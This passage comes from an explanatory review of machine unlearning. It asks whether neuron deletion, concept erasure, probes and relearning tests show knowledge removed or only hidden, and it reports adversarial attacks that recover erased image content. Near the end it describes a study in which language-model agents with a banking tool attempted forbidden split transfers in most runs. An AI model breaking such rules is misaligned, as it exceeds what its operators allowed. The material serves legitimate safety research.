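| Occupation | 2,279 to 5,202 | 120.1 to 125.3 |
| Work location | 58.0 to 140.0 | 138.0 to 151.9 |

The erasure was fairly selective. Perplexity rose by 37% to 141% on the erased relation and by at most about 10% on other relations. That is a large effect for 20 neurons, about 0.05% of those in the feed-forward blocks.

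However, this is far from removing the knowledge. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct answers, and low values pull that mean down strongly. For citizenship, the mean fell only from about 3.6% to 2.6%. For place of birth and occupation, it was already below 0.1% before the erasure, so the model had little reliable knowledge of those relations to lose.

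The authors call the experiment preliminary. They note that they tested only facts with one-word answers in fill-in-the-blank sentences, and they leave open whether a model can use stored facts in other ways, such as for reasoning. Developers can address scattered knowledge by training a network from the start so that chosen knowledge gathers in chosen neurons, but this doesn't help with a model that already exists.

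### Deleting concepts from image generators

The usual kind of image generator, a diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the user's prompt. Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, erase a concept from such a model without any training. To find the weights behind Van Gogh's style, they run the model on prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and on matching prompts such as "a cat". For each set of prompts, the weight W from neuron j to output i gets the score

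S(i, j) = |W(i, j)| × size of neuron j's activations

They select a weight if its score on the Van Gogh prompts is among the highest for that output and is also higher than its score on the plain prompts. Since W is the same for both sets, the second condition depends only on whether the neuron is more active when the prompt mentions Van Gogh. They combine the weights selected in about the first 10 of 50 steps and set them to zero, which removes about 0.12% of the model.

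The researchers tested erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The original model produced nudity for 796 of them and the edited model for 47, a reduction of 94%. Two earlier methods that change the weights achieved reductions of 88% and 86%. In a separate test, erasing artists' styles slightly reduced the quality of unrelated images. Their distance from real photographs, on a standard measure, rose from 14.5 to 16.9 on average over five artists.

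Chavhan and colleagues point out that a company could publish such a model without worrying that people would delete a safeguard from it, as they could with a filter or an added layer. But the model can still produce the erased content without the deleted weights. An attack that searches for small changes to the prompt got it to produce nudity in 64.8% of attempts, compared with 76% to 98% for the other erasure methods tested.

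The deletions also affected related concepts. When the researchers erased the English springer, a breed of spaniel, a few related dog breeds disappeared too. In another experiment, they tried to change the gender of people in the images by deleting weights linked to men or women, but this sometimes removed the person altogether.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, instead learned a mask of zeros and ones for the neurons of FLUX, an image generator with 12 billion weights. Their training compares only finished images. It pushes the masked model's image for an unwanted prompt toward the original model's image for no prompt, and keeps images for harmless prompts close to the original's. The share of images in which the unwanted concept remained recognisable fell from 100% to 10% for characters such as Batman, and from 37% to 1% for artists'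 styles. For guns, knives and drugs it fell only to 43%, but the five other methods tested left it at 78% or more.

### OrthoEraser and entangled features

In *OrthoEraser*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) disable "neurons" that are features of a sparse autoencoder, not neurons of the original network. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network, trained here to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature should ideally stand for one concept, which few neurons do. The researchers then chose the features that were much more active for sexual prompts than for matched harmless ones.

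To see what else might suffer, they subtracted the chosen features from the activations and recomputed all the others. The harmless features that changed most are "coupled" to the unwanted ones. If d is the combined contribution of the unwanted features and P projects onto the directions of the coupled ones, the method computes

d* = d − Pd

h′ = h − 3d*

The first step removes from d every component along the coupled features, so the subtraction in the second step does not affect those directions. The factor of 3 came from experiments in which smaller values left some unwanted content and larger ones began to distort the images. OrthoEraser makes these changes while the model runs and leaves the original weights unchanged, so it could equally count as an added layer.

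The researchers counted the exposed body parts that a detector found in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Intervention | Detections |
|---|---|
| None | 646 |
| Chosen features amplified | 691 |
| Same number of random features suppressed | 598 |
| Chosen features erased with OrthoEraser | 5 |

Amplifying the chosen features was meant to confirm that they cause the unwanted content. Detections rose by 45, but this is smaller than the drop of 48 from suppressing random features, so the check is weak on its own. The fall to 5 is much stronger evidence that the features matter.

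The evidence that the projection protects other content is harder to judge. Shi and colleagues report an image-quality score of 1.15, compared with 16.64 for suppressing the chosen features directly (lower is better). They say the score measures distance from the original model's images, but the scores they list for other methods look more like distances from real photographs. Chavhan and colleagues found that even an unedited Stable Diffusion model scored 14.5 against real photographs. The tenfold improvement may therefore come largely from comparing scores measured against different sets of images. OrthoEraser also scored better on a separate measure of how well images match their prompts, but by much less (31.33 against 30.87, with 31.34 for the original model).

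Some attacks still worked with OrthoEraser running. On one collection of prompts designed to defeat safeguards, the success rate fell from 98.7% on the original model to 34.6%. On a second collection, it fell from 83.1% to 2.7%.

### Smaller targets than a whole neuron

The lost dog breeds and the coupled features both arise because one neuron often serves several concepts. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is by ranking neurons in GPT-2 by how active they were for each class of text in a dataset, then taking the top 30% for each class. The sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, whereas two random sets of that size would overlap by about 30%. The knowledge neurons in BERT overlapped less. Two facts about the same relation shared an average of 1.23 of their roughly four neurons, and facts about different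 relations shared almost none.

One response is to delete single weights instead of disabling whole neurons, as in *ConceptPrune* and the last row of the small network's table. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on eight months of small experiments with language models, supports this choice. It found that deleting weights by importance worked "much better" than disabling neurons that were active on the forget set and inactive on the retain set. It still lists both among its failed methods, because neither made forgetting robust. After almost every method tried, a little further training brought the capability back. The report suggests that unlearning may often hide a capability, perhaps by having other neurons drown it out.

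A developer can also cut the connections between larger parts of a network. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) describe GPT-2 Small as 158 components joined by 11,611 connections. The components are mostly attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and feed-forward blocks. When the method cuts a connection, the receiving component gets zero or the sender's average output instead of the actual output. Every other component still receives the actual output, so a component that serves several purposes can keep most of them.

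To choose which connections to cut, the researchers trained a mask to make the model worse at predicting abusive forum posts while keeping it good at predicting ordinary web text, with as few cuts as possible. The results below are for prompts taken from such posts. Toxicity is a classifier's score between 0 and 1, and the error columns give the model's prediction error.

| Model | Toxicity of replies | Toxicity where the original scored above 0.9 | Error on toxic text | Error on ordinary text | Error on ordinary text after a toxic passage |
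|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.95 | 4.26 | 4.62 |
| 12 connections cut (zero) | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.03 | 4.28 | 4.62 |
| 84 connections cut (average) | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.90 | 4.18 | 4.52 |
| Weights retrained for the same goal | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.82 | 4.24 | 7.40 |

Cutting 12 connections made the replies noticeably less toxic and barely worsened the model's performance on ordinary text, but much of the toxicity remained. Changing the weights nearly eliminated the toxicity, but the model then did badly on ordinary text that followed a toxic passage.

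When Li and colleagues cut the connections, the model wrote fewer abusive replies, but its error on toxic text hardly changed, and with 84 cuts the error fell slightly. They had defined success as a high error on such text, so the cuts failed by their own measure. The model could still predict abusive posts about as well as before, and this remaining ability is measurable from its output probabilities, without a probe.

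Haider and colleagues divide up the neuron's activations instead. They found that a neuron's values for one concept tend to cluster around an average, often a different average from that for another concept. In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, for example, one neuron took middling values for news stories about microprocessors and higher ones for technology stories about subscription plans and share listings. For each concept they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the neuron's values, and intervene only when its activation lies in the range

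μ − τσ to μ + τσ

where τ sets the width. Suppose that a neuron averages 4 for an unwanted concept and 1 for a harmless one, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. With τ = 2, the mask acts between 3 and 5 and leaves the harmless concept alone.

Compared with masking whole neurons, this reduced the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points, and by up to 14 in the Llama model. It works less well where the ranges overlap, which they do substantially in early layers. It also needs inputs labeled by concept, and because the rule depends on the activation for each input, a developer can't apply it once by deleting weights. The neuron's knowledge of the unwanted concept therefore stays in the model, so this method removes no more of it than masking the whole neuron would.

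### Self-repair

Even a perfectly chosen set of neurons may have less effect than expected, because later parts of a network partly make up for a disabled one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this by disabling attention heads one at a time. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and measured the change in the logit of the correct next token. They define

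self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

where the direct effect is what the head itself adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit drops by only 0.2 without it, the rest of the network has made up 0.3.

They found self-repair in several families of models, on ordinary text from the models' training data. It was rarely complete and varied greatly. The same head might have almost no backup for one token and more than full backup for another, so that disabling the head improved the prediction.

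Part of the effect needs no backup component. Language models rescale their activations before computing the logits, roughly by dividing them by their overall size. Suppose the small network did this too. The length of (2, 1, 1) is √6, or about 2.45, so A's logit would be 3 / 2.45 ≈ 1.22, of which neuron 1 contributes 0.82. Zeroing neuron 1 leaves (0, 1, 1), whose length is about 1.41, so A's logit becomes 1 / 1.41 ≈ 0.71. The logit drops by 0.52 instead of 0.82 because dividing by a smaller number increases neuron 2's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that such rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components added, and cancel less when one of those components is missing.

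The experiments disabled attention heads, so the amounts may differ for feed-forward neurons. But the rescaling applies to anything that adds to the activations, and it affects both finding neurons and disabling them. A search that scores neurons by the effect of switching them off will underrate any neuron with a good backup, and disabling the neurons it finds will suppress the answer less than their direct contributions suggest.

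Learned masks handle self-repair better than one-at-a-time scoring does, because they are trained on the network's final output, which reflects any compensation. If a backup restores the answer, training can weaken the backup too. But this works only for the inputs used in training. Self-repair varies greatly between prompts, so a mask that suppresses an answer in training may not suppress it when a user words the question differently.

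## How researchers test whether the knowledge remains

A model may stop giving an unwanted answer without losing the knowledge behind it. Evaluators often use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. If the small network gave A a probability of 0.45 and B 0.46, greedy decoding would never output A, but ordinary sampling would output it in 45% of attempts. Ren and colleagues point out that unlearned models sometimes give a forgotten answer a high probability without generating it, and they recommend measuring the whole distribution of outputs.

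A slight change to the input can also bring an answer back. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, slightly altered photographs that image classifiers were supposed to have forgotten. For over 7% of the forgotten photographs from CIFAR-10, the unlearned model still recognised altered versions that a model retrained without those photographs did not.

Identical outputs don't show that the knowledge is gone. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove that a model can give the same outputs as a retrained one on every example while its activations differ. Suppose the small network had a fourth neuron whose weights to A, B and C were all zero. Its activation could be 5 for every photograph in the forget set and 0 for all the others without changing any output, but anyone who read that neuron could pick out the forget set.

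### Probes on activations

A probe tests for such traces directly. Yong and colleagues used seven published methods to make a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, forget the airplanes in CIFAR-10. They then froze each network and trained a new final layer on all ten classes, with the original labels. If the activations no longer separated airplanes from the other classes, the new layer should have failed to recognize airplanes. The table leaves out two methods that badly damaged the model's accuracy on other classes.

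| Model | Airplanes, model's own output | Airplanes, probe | Other classes, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Retrained without airplanes | 0% | 45.1% | 98.3% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 98.1% |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 97.4% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 70.2% | 96.5% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 97.5% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% | 98.1% |

The second row is the most useful because it gives a baseline for the others. The retrained model learned nothing from the airplane photographs, yet the probe identified 45.1% of them, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Features the network learned from other pictures evidently help to separate airplanes too, and the probe was trained on labeled airplanes. Without a retrained model for comparison, a researcher who found 45% in an unlearned model would probably conclude that the knowledge had survived. For the last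 four methods, only the amount above 45% is evidence that knowledge remains.

A probe can also miss knowledge that a model still has, because the probe reads activations and a model may hold a fact in its weights without the fact appearing in its activations for a particular prompt. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives the example of RMU, which scrambles a language model's activations for hazardous questions. Probes of RMU models don't reach high accuracy, but some reworded prompts still get the models to answer.

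Instead of looking for one class, a researcher can compare the overall pattern of activations in two models. Yong and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA). If X and Y list two models' activations for the same photographs, then

CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ × ‖YYᵀ‖)

XXᵀ contains the similarity between the first model's activations for each pair of photographs, and YYᵀ contains the same for the second model. CKA measures how closely the two matrices match, with 1 being a perfect match. Because training involves chance, the researchers retrained ten models without airplanes and compared them with one another. On airplane photographs, CKA between these models was between about 0.78 and 0.84. An eleventh retrained model, held out as a check, scored 0.80 against the ten. The original model scored 0.58, and the seven unlearned models scored between 0.02 and 0.63.

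All seven therefore differ from retrained models by more than chance would explain. But this doesn't establish that they retain knowledge of airplanes. Amnesiac scored 0.09, far below the original model, so it had moved further from the retrained models, which could as easily result from damage as from retained knowledge. The two tests also give conflicting results for SCRUB. Its probe score was almost identical to the retrained model's, but its CKA of 0.52 was lower than the original's. Yong and colleagues claim only that a score outside the interval shows a mismatch with retraining. They say that a score inside it would not certify complete forgetting.

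### Restoring internal features

Jang and Lee tested whether intervening in a network could make a forgotten class reappear. They took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of photographs, and trained it further on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet. They then used twelve unlearning methods to make it forget birds in CIFAR-10 and gas pumps in ImageNette.

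The researchers used sparse autoencoders, as in OrthoEraser, to split the activations at layers 8, 9 and 10 into features. They ranked the features for each class by F1, which combines precision (the share of images activating the feature that show the class) and recall (the share of the class's images that activate the feature). They kept the top 20 features for birds and the top 40 for gas pumps. The selection was good, because deleting these features lowered accuracy on the class by 83 to 99 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than one point.

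They then ran the original and the unlearned model on the same image and changed each chosen feature f in the unlearned model to

f′ = f_unlearned + α × (f_original − f_unlearned)

with α = 10. The autoencoder turned the altered features back into activations, and the rest of the unlearned network processed them as usual. The paper counts a large rise in accuracy on the forgotten class as a sign of suppression, and little or no rise as a sign of deletion. The table gives accuracy before the intervention and the highest accuracy after it at any of the three layers.

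| Method | Birds, before | Birds, restored | Gas pumps, before | Gas pumps, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 0% | 99.6% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Finetune | 46.9% | 94.0% | 0% | 84.7% |
| AdvNegGrad | 0% | 100% | 0% | 82.0% |
| RandomLabel | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.8% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100% | 0% | 95.9% |
| SalUn | 0% | 96.3% | 0% | 100% |
| L1-Sparse | 0% | 99.4% | 0% | 96.9% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 86.7% | 0% | 82.3% |
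| SSD | 1.3% | 48.3% | 0% | 38.6% |
| CF-K | 12.2% | 27.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Bad-T | 9.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| EU-K | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Eight of the twelve methods exceeded 80% on both datasets. Results depended heavily on the layer: with SCRUB, restoring the features for gas pumps achieved only 0.3% at layer 8 and 0.5% at layer 9, but 95.9% at layer 10. Jang and Lee conclude that methods which mainly adjust the outputs or the training objective leave the intermediate features usable. The methods that best resisted restoration either weaken selected weights, like SSD, or reset whole layers, like EU-K.

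The high scores are harder to interpret than the paper suggests, because the restored features come from the original model, which can recognise birds. With α = 1, the formula would copy the original's value, but with α = 10, a feature at 0 in the unlearned model and 1 in the original becomes 10. A high score shows that the unlearned model's later layers still turn strong bird features into the answer "bird", but not that the model can still compute those features from a photograph.

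A network can also get a low score while keeping the knowledge. If unlearning left a feature untouched, the two values would be equal and the formula would add nothing to the score. A network whose only change was a mask on the label "bird" would therefore score 0%, which the paper treats as a sign of deletion, even though all its bird features were intact. EU-K could also score 0% with its features intact if the layers it resets all come after the layer being tested. Resetting those layers would remove the link between the features and the label without changing the features.

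In the first row, "Retrain" means that the researchers returned to the pretrained network and trained it without the forgotten class. Restoration still worked almost perfectly. They infer that features from the earlier pretraining persist, which is plausible, but the restoration test itself may produce most of the recovered accuracy. A network trained from random weights without any birds would help distinguish these explanations, but none of the twelve networks was trained that way. Until someone runs that control, a restored accuracy of 96% can't show that a method did worse than retraining. Jang and Lee acknowledge some other limits: they tested one type of network on whole classes, and sparse autoencoders can find features even in networks with random weights.

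### Neurons that oppose an answer

Attribution, which Dai and colleagues used to locate knowledge neurons, can also test what unlearning did to them. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, compute the influence of each neuron on an answer before and after unlearning:

influence = h × ∂P/∂h

where h is the neuron's activation and P the probability of the answer. Erasing the knowledge should make the positive influences shrink. If unlearning only hides it, they should persist while new negative influences appear.

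In the small network, neuron 1 has an influence of about 0.34 on A. Setting the neuron to zero reduces that to 0. Suppose instead that unlearning leaves neuron 1 unchanged and adds a neuron with an activation of 1 and a weight of −3 towards A. The logit of A falls from 3 to 0 and its probability from 0.79 to 0.16. Neuron 1 still has an influence of 0.26 and the new neuron has an influence of −0.39, so anything that disrupts the new neuron will bring A back.

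Yang and colleagues made Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion weights, forget facts about celebrities, and found this second pattern with most of the methods they tried. Negative influences grew much more than positive ones shrank. They call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons". With gradient difference, which trains in reverse on the forget set and normally on the retain set, positive influence fell only in the last layers. The spurious unlearning neurons were mostly in the parts of the attention heads that determine which tokens the model connects.

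The researchers also developed SSIUU, which adds a penalty to gradient difference whenever a negative influence changes. To see whether the forgotten facts would return, they trained the unlearned models further on either 10% of those facts or 1,000 unrelated instructions. They then tested the models on the remaining forgotten facts. Before this training, every model scored 0%.

| Method | Llama, after 10% of the facts | Llama, after unrelated instructions | Qwen, after 10% of the facts | Qwen, after unrelated instructions |
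|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 16.7% | 52.6% | 63.6% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 33.3% | 27.8% | 23.3% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 14.3% | 42.1% | 23.8% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.6% | 23.3% | 18.2% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 13.3% | 4.8% | 13.0% |

The starting scores are zero partly because the researchers kept only the questions that the unlearned model got wrong. Each question had three possible answers, so a model that had lost the facts would get about a third right if the further training reshuffled its guesses. A score of 68.4% is therefore strong evidence of recovery, and 16.7% is no evidence of it. For Llama, the unrelated instructions never raised accuracy clearly above a third, although the paper treats these scores as recovered knowledge. SSIUU's 4.8% is well below the guessing rate, which suggests that the model kept its wrong answers.

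Accuracy below chance can show that knowledge remains. The researchers applied the unembedding matrix to the activations of intermediate layers and checked whether the correct answer or a random wrong one scored higher. After unlearning with gradient difference, the correct answer scored higher only about 20% of the time in some later layers, so always picking the lower-scoring answer would have been right about 80% of the time. With SSIUU, the correct answer scored higher close to 50% of the time, as expected of a model that can't tell the answers apart.

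Attribution can also mislead, because the slope of the probability flattens as the probability approaches zero. If the opposing neuron in the small network had a weight of −10, A's probability would be about 0.0002, and neuron 1's influence would fall to about 0.0003. Neuron 1 would look erased even though its activation and weights hadn't changed.

### How preference training avoids toxic components

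In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found a different way for knowledge to remain in a model. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common technique for making a chatbot's answers more acceptable. DPO trains a model on pairs of texts, making the preferred text more likely and the other less likely.

Lee and colleagues first trained a probe on the last layer of GPT-2 medium to separate toxic online comments from harmless ones, and it correctly classified 94% of held-out comments. They then searched the network for neurons whose outgoing weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Many of these neurons raised the logits of insults and swear words. Subtracting one of these directions from the final activations lowered the average toxicity of GPT-2's replies to a set of provocative prompts from 0.453 to between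 0.245 and 0.305, so the directions affect what the model writes.

DPO lowered toxicity further, to 0.208. Yet the researchers found that it had hardly changed the weights anywhere in the network, and the toxic neurons were still intact. Those neurons now fired less strongly because many tiny adjustments in earlier layers added up to an offset, which moved the activations away from the patterns that trigger them. To check this explanation, Lee and colleagues multiplied the incoming weights of seven toxic neurons by ten, so that they would fire more easily. Toxicity rose to 0.458, almost exactly its original level, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as it had just after DPO.

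Comparing the weights gives better evidence, because a tenfold increase might make even a weak neuron matter. The comparison is also unusually direct, since it shows that the components are still there without a probe or further training. But it works only if the researcher has the original model and knows which components to compare. GPT-2 medium is also a small model. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were slight because DPO penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, so other kinds of training may alter the components more.

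### Retraining on some facts and testing others

In a relearning test, a researcher trains an unlearned model a little more and measures how quickly the forgotten knowledge returns. But training on a fact also teaches it. If the model is trained on the sentence "The World Health Organization was founded in 1948" and then gives the right date, the researcher can't tell whether it remembered the date or just learned it.

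Deeb and Roger solve this by randomly dividing the unlearned facts into two sets, T and V. They then train the model on T and test it only on V. They choose independent facts, so knowing those in T doesn't help the model guess those in V. If accuracy on V still rises, the training must have undone whatever kept the model from using those facts, since it can't have taught them.

Their definition of removal is correspondingly strict. Let Y be the answer to a question, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

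I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Had the WHO been founded in 1949 instead, the unlearned weights should have come out no differently, apart from the randomness of training.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and four sets of facts. Three contained knowledge from pretraining, the model's original training on a huge body of text: the years of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from MMLU, and hazardous knowledge from WMDP with overlapping questions taken out. In each run, the researchers trained on 628 questions and tested on another 157. They unlearned the facts from plain sentences but trained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that the model had to lose the fact and not merely one wording of it. They report the result as

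recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model / accuracy on V of the original model

with both models measured after training on T. For all three sets and all three unlearning methods tested, the recovery rate was at least 88%. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When the researchers applied RMU to the historical dates so forcefully that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, training on T still recovered most of the dates.

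The fourth set, which paired random names with random years of birth, gave a different result. The researchers first had to teach the model these facts by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. Recovery after RMU was still high, but after the other two methods it was below 35%, roughly what guessing would produce with four options per question. For example, if the original model scored 80%, a guessing model's 25% would be a recovery rate of 31%. Those two methods may therefore have removed the facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is easy to reverse, though they note that this result comes from one dataset. If they are right, benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model invented facts before making it forget them, will overstate how well the same methods work on knowledge from pretraining. Ren and colleagues also consider such newly taught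 knowledge easier to control.

Researchers also tried the test on knowledge they knew was hidden rather than removed. They taught the model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers. They then froze that half, so the original traces had to remain there, and made the model unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly brought accuracy on the others back to 83%.

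The test can also miss knowledge that remains. A method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might pass, because undoing the hiding for T would leave V hidden. The test doesn't cover skills such as programming, because nobody can divide them into independent halves.

A rise in multiple-choice accuracy can also overstate how much knowledge was recovered. The LessWrong forum post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* qualitatively checked answers to WMDP questions and found that only 40–47% of the recovered answers seemed genuine. The rest came with contradictory reasoning or degenerate text. For one method, general knowledge scores also rose, so the further training may have improved the model generally.

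### Stored or rebuilt

Suppose a developer makes a language model forget Spanish. Someone then trains it on a few hundred Spanish sentences, and it can translate texts full of words that were not in them. The Spanish may still have been in the weights. But the model also knows Portuguese and Italian, and it may have used them to learn Spanish quickly, as a person who knew both could. Splitting the material as Deeb and Roger do doesn't help here, because much of one half of a language can be inferred from the other.

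Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that this kind of confusion affects much of the evidence against unlearning. Some tests give the model so much new information that they may re-teach it the knowledge they are meant to detect. Feng and colleagues recommend that tests add as little information as possible.

Several researchers have tried to follow that principle. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) requires that the relearning data contain no direct information about the test questions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content even when they are further trained on a separate, harmless dataset. Using such data makes it less likely that the further training re-taught the content, but the model could still be rebuilding it from related knowledge that the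 unlearning did not target.

A retrained reference model provides the missing comparison. In the Spanish example, this second model would learn from the same data with all the Spanish removed. Both models then get the same few hundred sentences and take the same test. Suppose the retrained model scores 60% and the unlearned one 90%. A model can reach 60% using only the new sentences and its other languages, so that part of the score isn't evidence of stored Spanish. The most likely explanation for the other 30 points is that the unlearned model kept some of the original Spanish. If both models had scored 90%, the recovery would not be evidence of stored Spanish.

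Yong and colleagues made this comparison with their image classifiers. They trained each model on five airplane photographs and counted the epochs, or passes through the training examples, it needed to recognise 90% of airplanes in new photographs.

| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without airplanes | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
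| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | n/a | n/a |

Most of the retrained models learned to recognise airplanes from five pictures, so recovery by itself is poor evidence that an unlearned model kept its knowledge. The models unlearned with SSD and POUR-D recovered sooner than the retrained ones and kept much more of their accuracy on other classes, which suggests that they still held some knowledge of airplanes. The model unlearned with SCRUB recovered in four or five epochs, but by then it was getting every other class wrong, so it may have been labelling nearly everything an airplane. Judged on speed alone, it would have looked like the clearest case of hidden knowledge. Each method was run only three times, so the differences are suggestive at best.

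Amnesiac never recovered, although the probe had identified 74.7% of airplanes from its activations. So an unlearned model can be harder to retrain than one that has never seen the class. *UNO* (2025) found the same with image generators trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. After brief training on 20 examples of the forgotten digit, all the unlearned models produced it less often than a retrained model did. A model with no trace of the digit should have learned it about as fast as the retrained one. The slower learning suggests that unlearning made the digit harder to relearn, but it doesn't show whether knowledge of the digit remains.

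Large language models rarely have a retrained reference model. Deeb and Roger's independent facts partly remove the need for one, because a model that had never seen these facts and couldn't infer them would have to guess. They could check this assumption for the random birthdays. A model that had never learned them reached at most 31.2% on V after training on T, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Checking it for the other three sets would have required a Llama 3 trained without those facts. Some of the 88% may therefore be rebuilt knowledge. This is most plausible for MMLU, where a capable model can sometimes reason its way to an answer, and least plausible for questions about the exact year of an event.

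## Does suppression leave the root cause in place?

Probes and relearning tests often find knowledge in a model that no longer appears in its outputs. Many researchers conclude that suppression treats only a symptom. In full, the argument runs:

1. An unwanted output has a cause in what the model learned.
2. Suppression leaves that cause in place.
3. A cause left in place can act again if the suppressor is absent, makes a mistake or gets undone.
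4. Suppression therefore doesn't solve the problem.

"Root cause" can mean the training data, the stored knowledge, or the disposition to use that knowledge. Suppose a chatbot explains how to purify a toxin. Its training data included papers on the method, its weights store what it learned from them, and it tends to answer such questions instead of refusing. Any of these can change without the others. Deleting the papers from a company's disks doesn't alter the weights. A model that refuses every question about toxins may still have the method stored in its weights. If the training data never included the method, the model may still answer with an invented one.

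### Outputs without a removable source

In one sense the first premise is true, because a model's outputs depend on its weights and its weights depend on its training. But the argument also implies that someone could find the cause and remove it, and sometimes there is nothing to remove. If Google Photos mislabelled Black people because it had trained on too few photographs of them, as two former employees said, the fix was to add data.

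Even when the data does contain the cause, removing the obvious examples may not stop the output. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training set had no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's own photographs of him, taken at places such as Disney World. When prompted with his name, the model can still draw a figure that a court might find too similar to Disney's. CommonCanvas is in effect a model retrained without those copyrighted pictures, which is the strictest standard of removal, so even meeting that standard doesn't guarantee that the output will disappear.

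A company that wanted to remove Spider-Man from a model's training data would have to decide how much to delete. If it deleted only the copyrighted images it could find, pictures of people in Spider-Man Halloween costumes would remain. Deleting everything related to comic books, spiders, human figures and the colours red and blue might work, but it would remove far more than intended.

Dangerous chemistry is even harder to remove, because a model can rebuild it from harmless knowledge. Bogen and colleagues point out that high-school chemistry is enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules. Making the molecules takes much more than a formula. Few people would want to remove high-school chemistry from a general-purpose model.

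The prompt can supply part of the cause too. Suppose a company retrains a model without one man's medical records, and a user then types in his address and other public details. The model may still infer his health from what it learned from similar people's records.

These cases illustrate two of the five mismatches that Bogen and colleagues find between the aims of unlearning and its methods: removing data doesn't guarantee that an output won't appear, and a model is not the same as its outputs. The other three are that suppressing an output doesn't remove the data behind it, that people can use harmless outputs to do harm, and that both removal and suppression can affect material they weren't meant to.

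It can also be hard to prove what caused an output. In a copyright case, a company might retrain its model without the plaintiff's picture, show that the new model produces much the same output, and argue that the picture made no difference. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because copies and imitations of the picture may remain in the training data. A different output wouldn't prove that the picture did make a difference either, since two models trained on identical data can produce noticeably different outputs.

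A defender of the argument could reply that the cause is the stored knowledge, wherever it came from. The first premise then holds, but removing the cause becomes a less attractive remedy if the knowledge is high-school chemistry.

### Attempted and completed violations

Output filters and masks change no weights, so they leave the root cause in place whichever meaning of "root cause" we choose. noyb's complaint about the false murder story relies on this. It is less certain that methods that change the network itself leave the root cause in place. Deleting a neuron's incoming weights can destroy the network's only means of detecting something, but preference training made GPT-2 less likely to write insults while leaving its toxic neurons intact.

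A disposition may also appear only in some situations, so a test can miss it. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested this with a simulated bank whose rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum to get round the limit. The researchers gave the same requests to two language models, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights and Mistral with 7 billion, under three conditions. In the first, the models could only reply in text. In the second, they could use a tool to transfer money, and forbidden transfers went through. In the third, they had the same tool, but the software blocked forbidden transfers. This let the researchers count attempted violations separately from completed ones.

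The experiment used 50 requests of each of five types, for 1,500 runs in total. The table gives the share of runs with the tool in which the model attempted or completed a forbidden transfer.

| Type of request | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Requiring arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claiming special authority | 44% | 26% |
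| Presented as an emergency | 12% | 18% |

When it could only reply in text, Llama never broke the rules. Mistral broke them on up to 18% of requests of some types, although the paper's abstract reports perfect compliance for both models.

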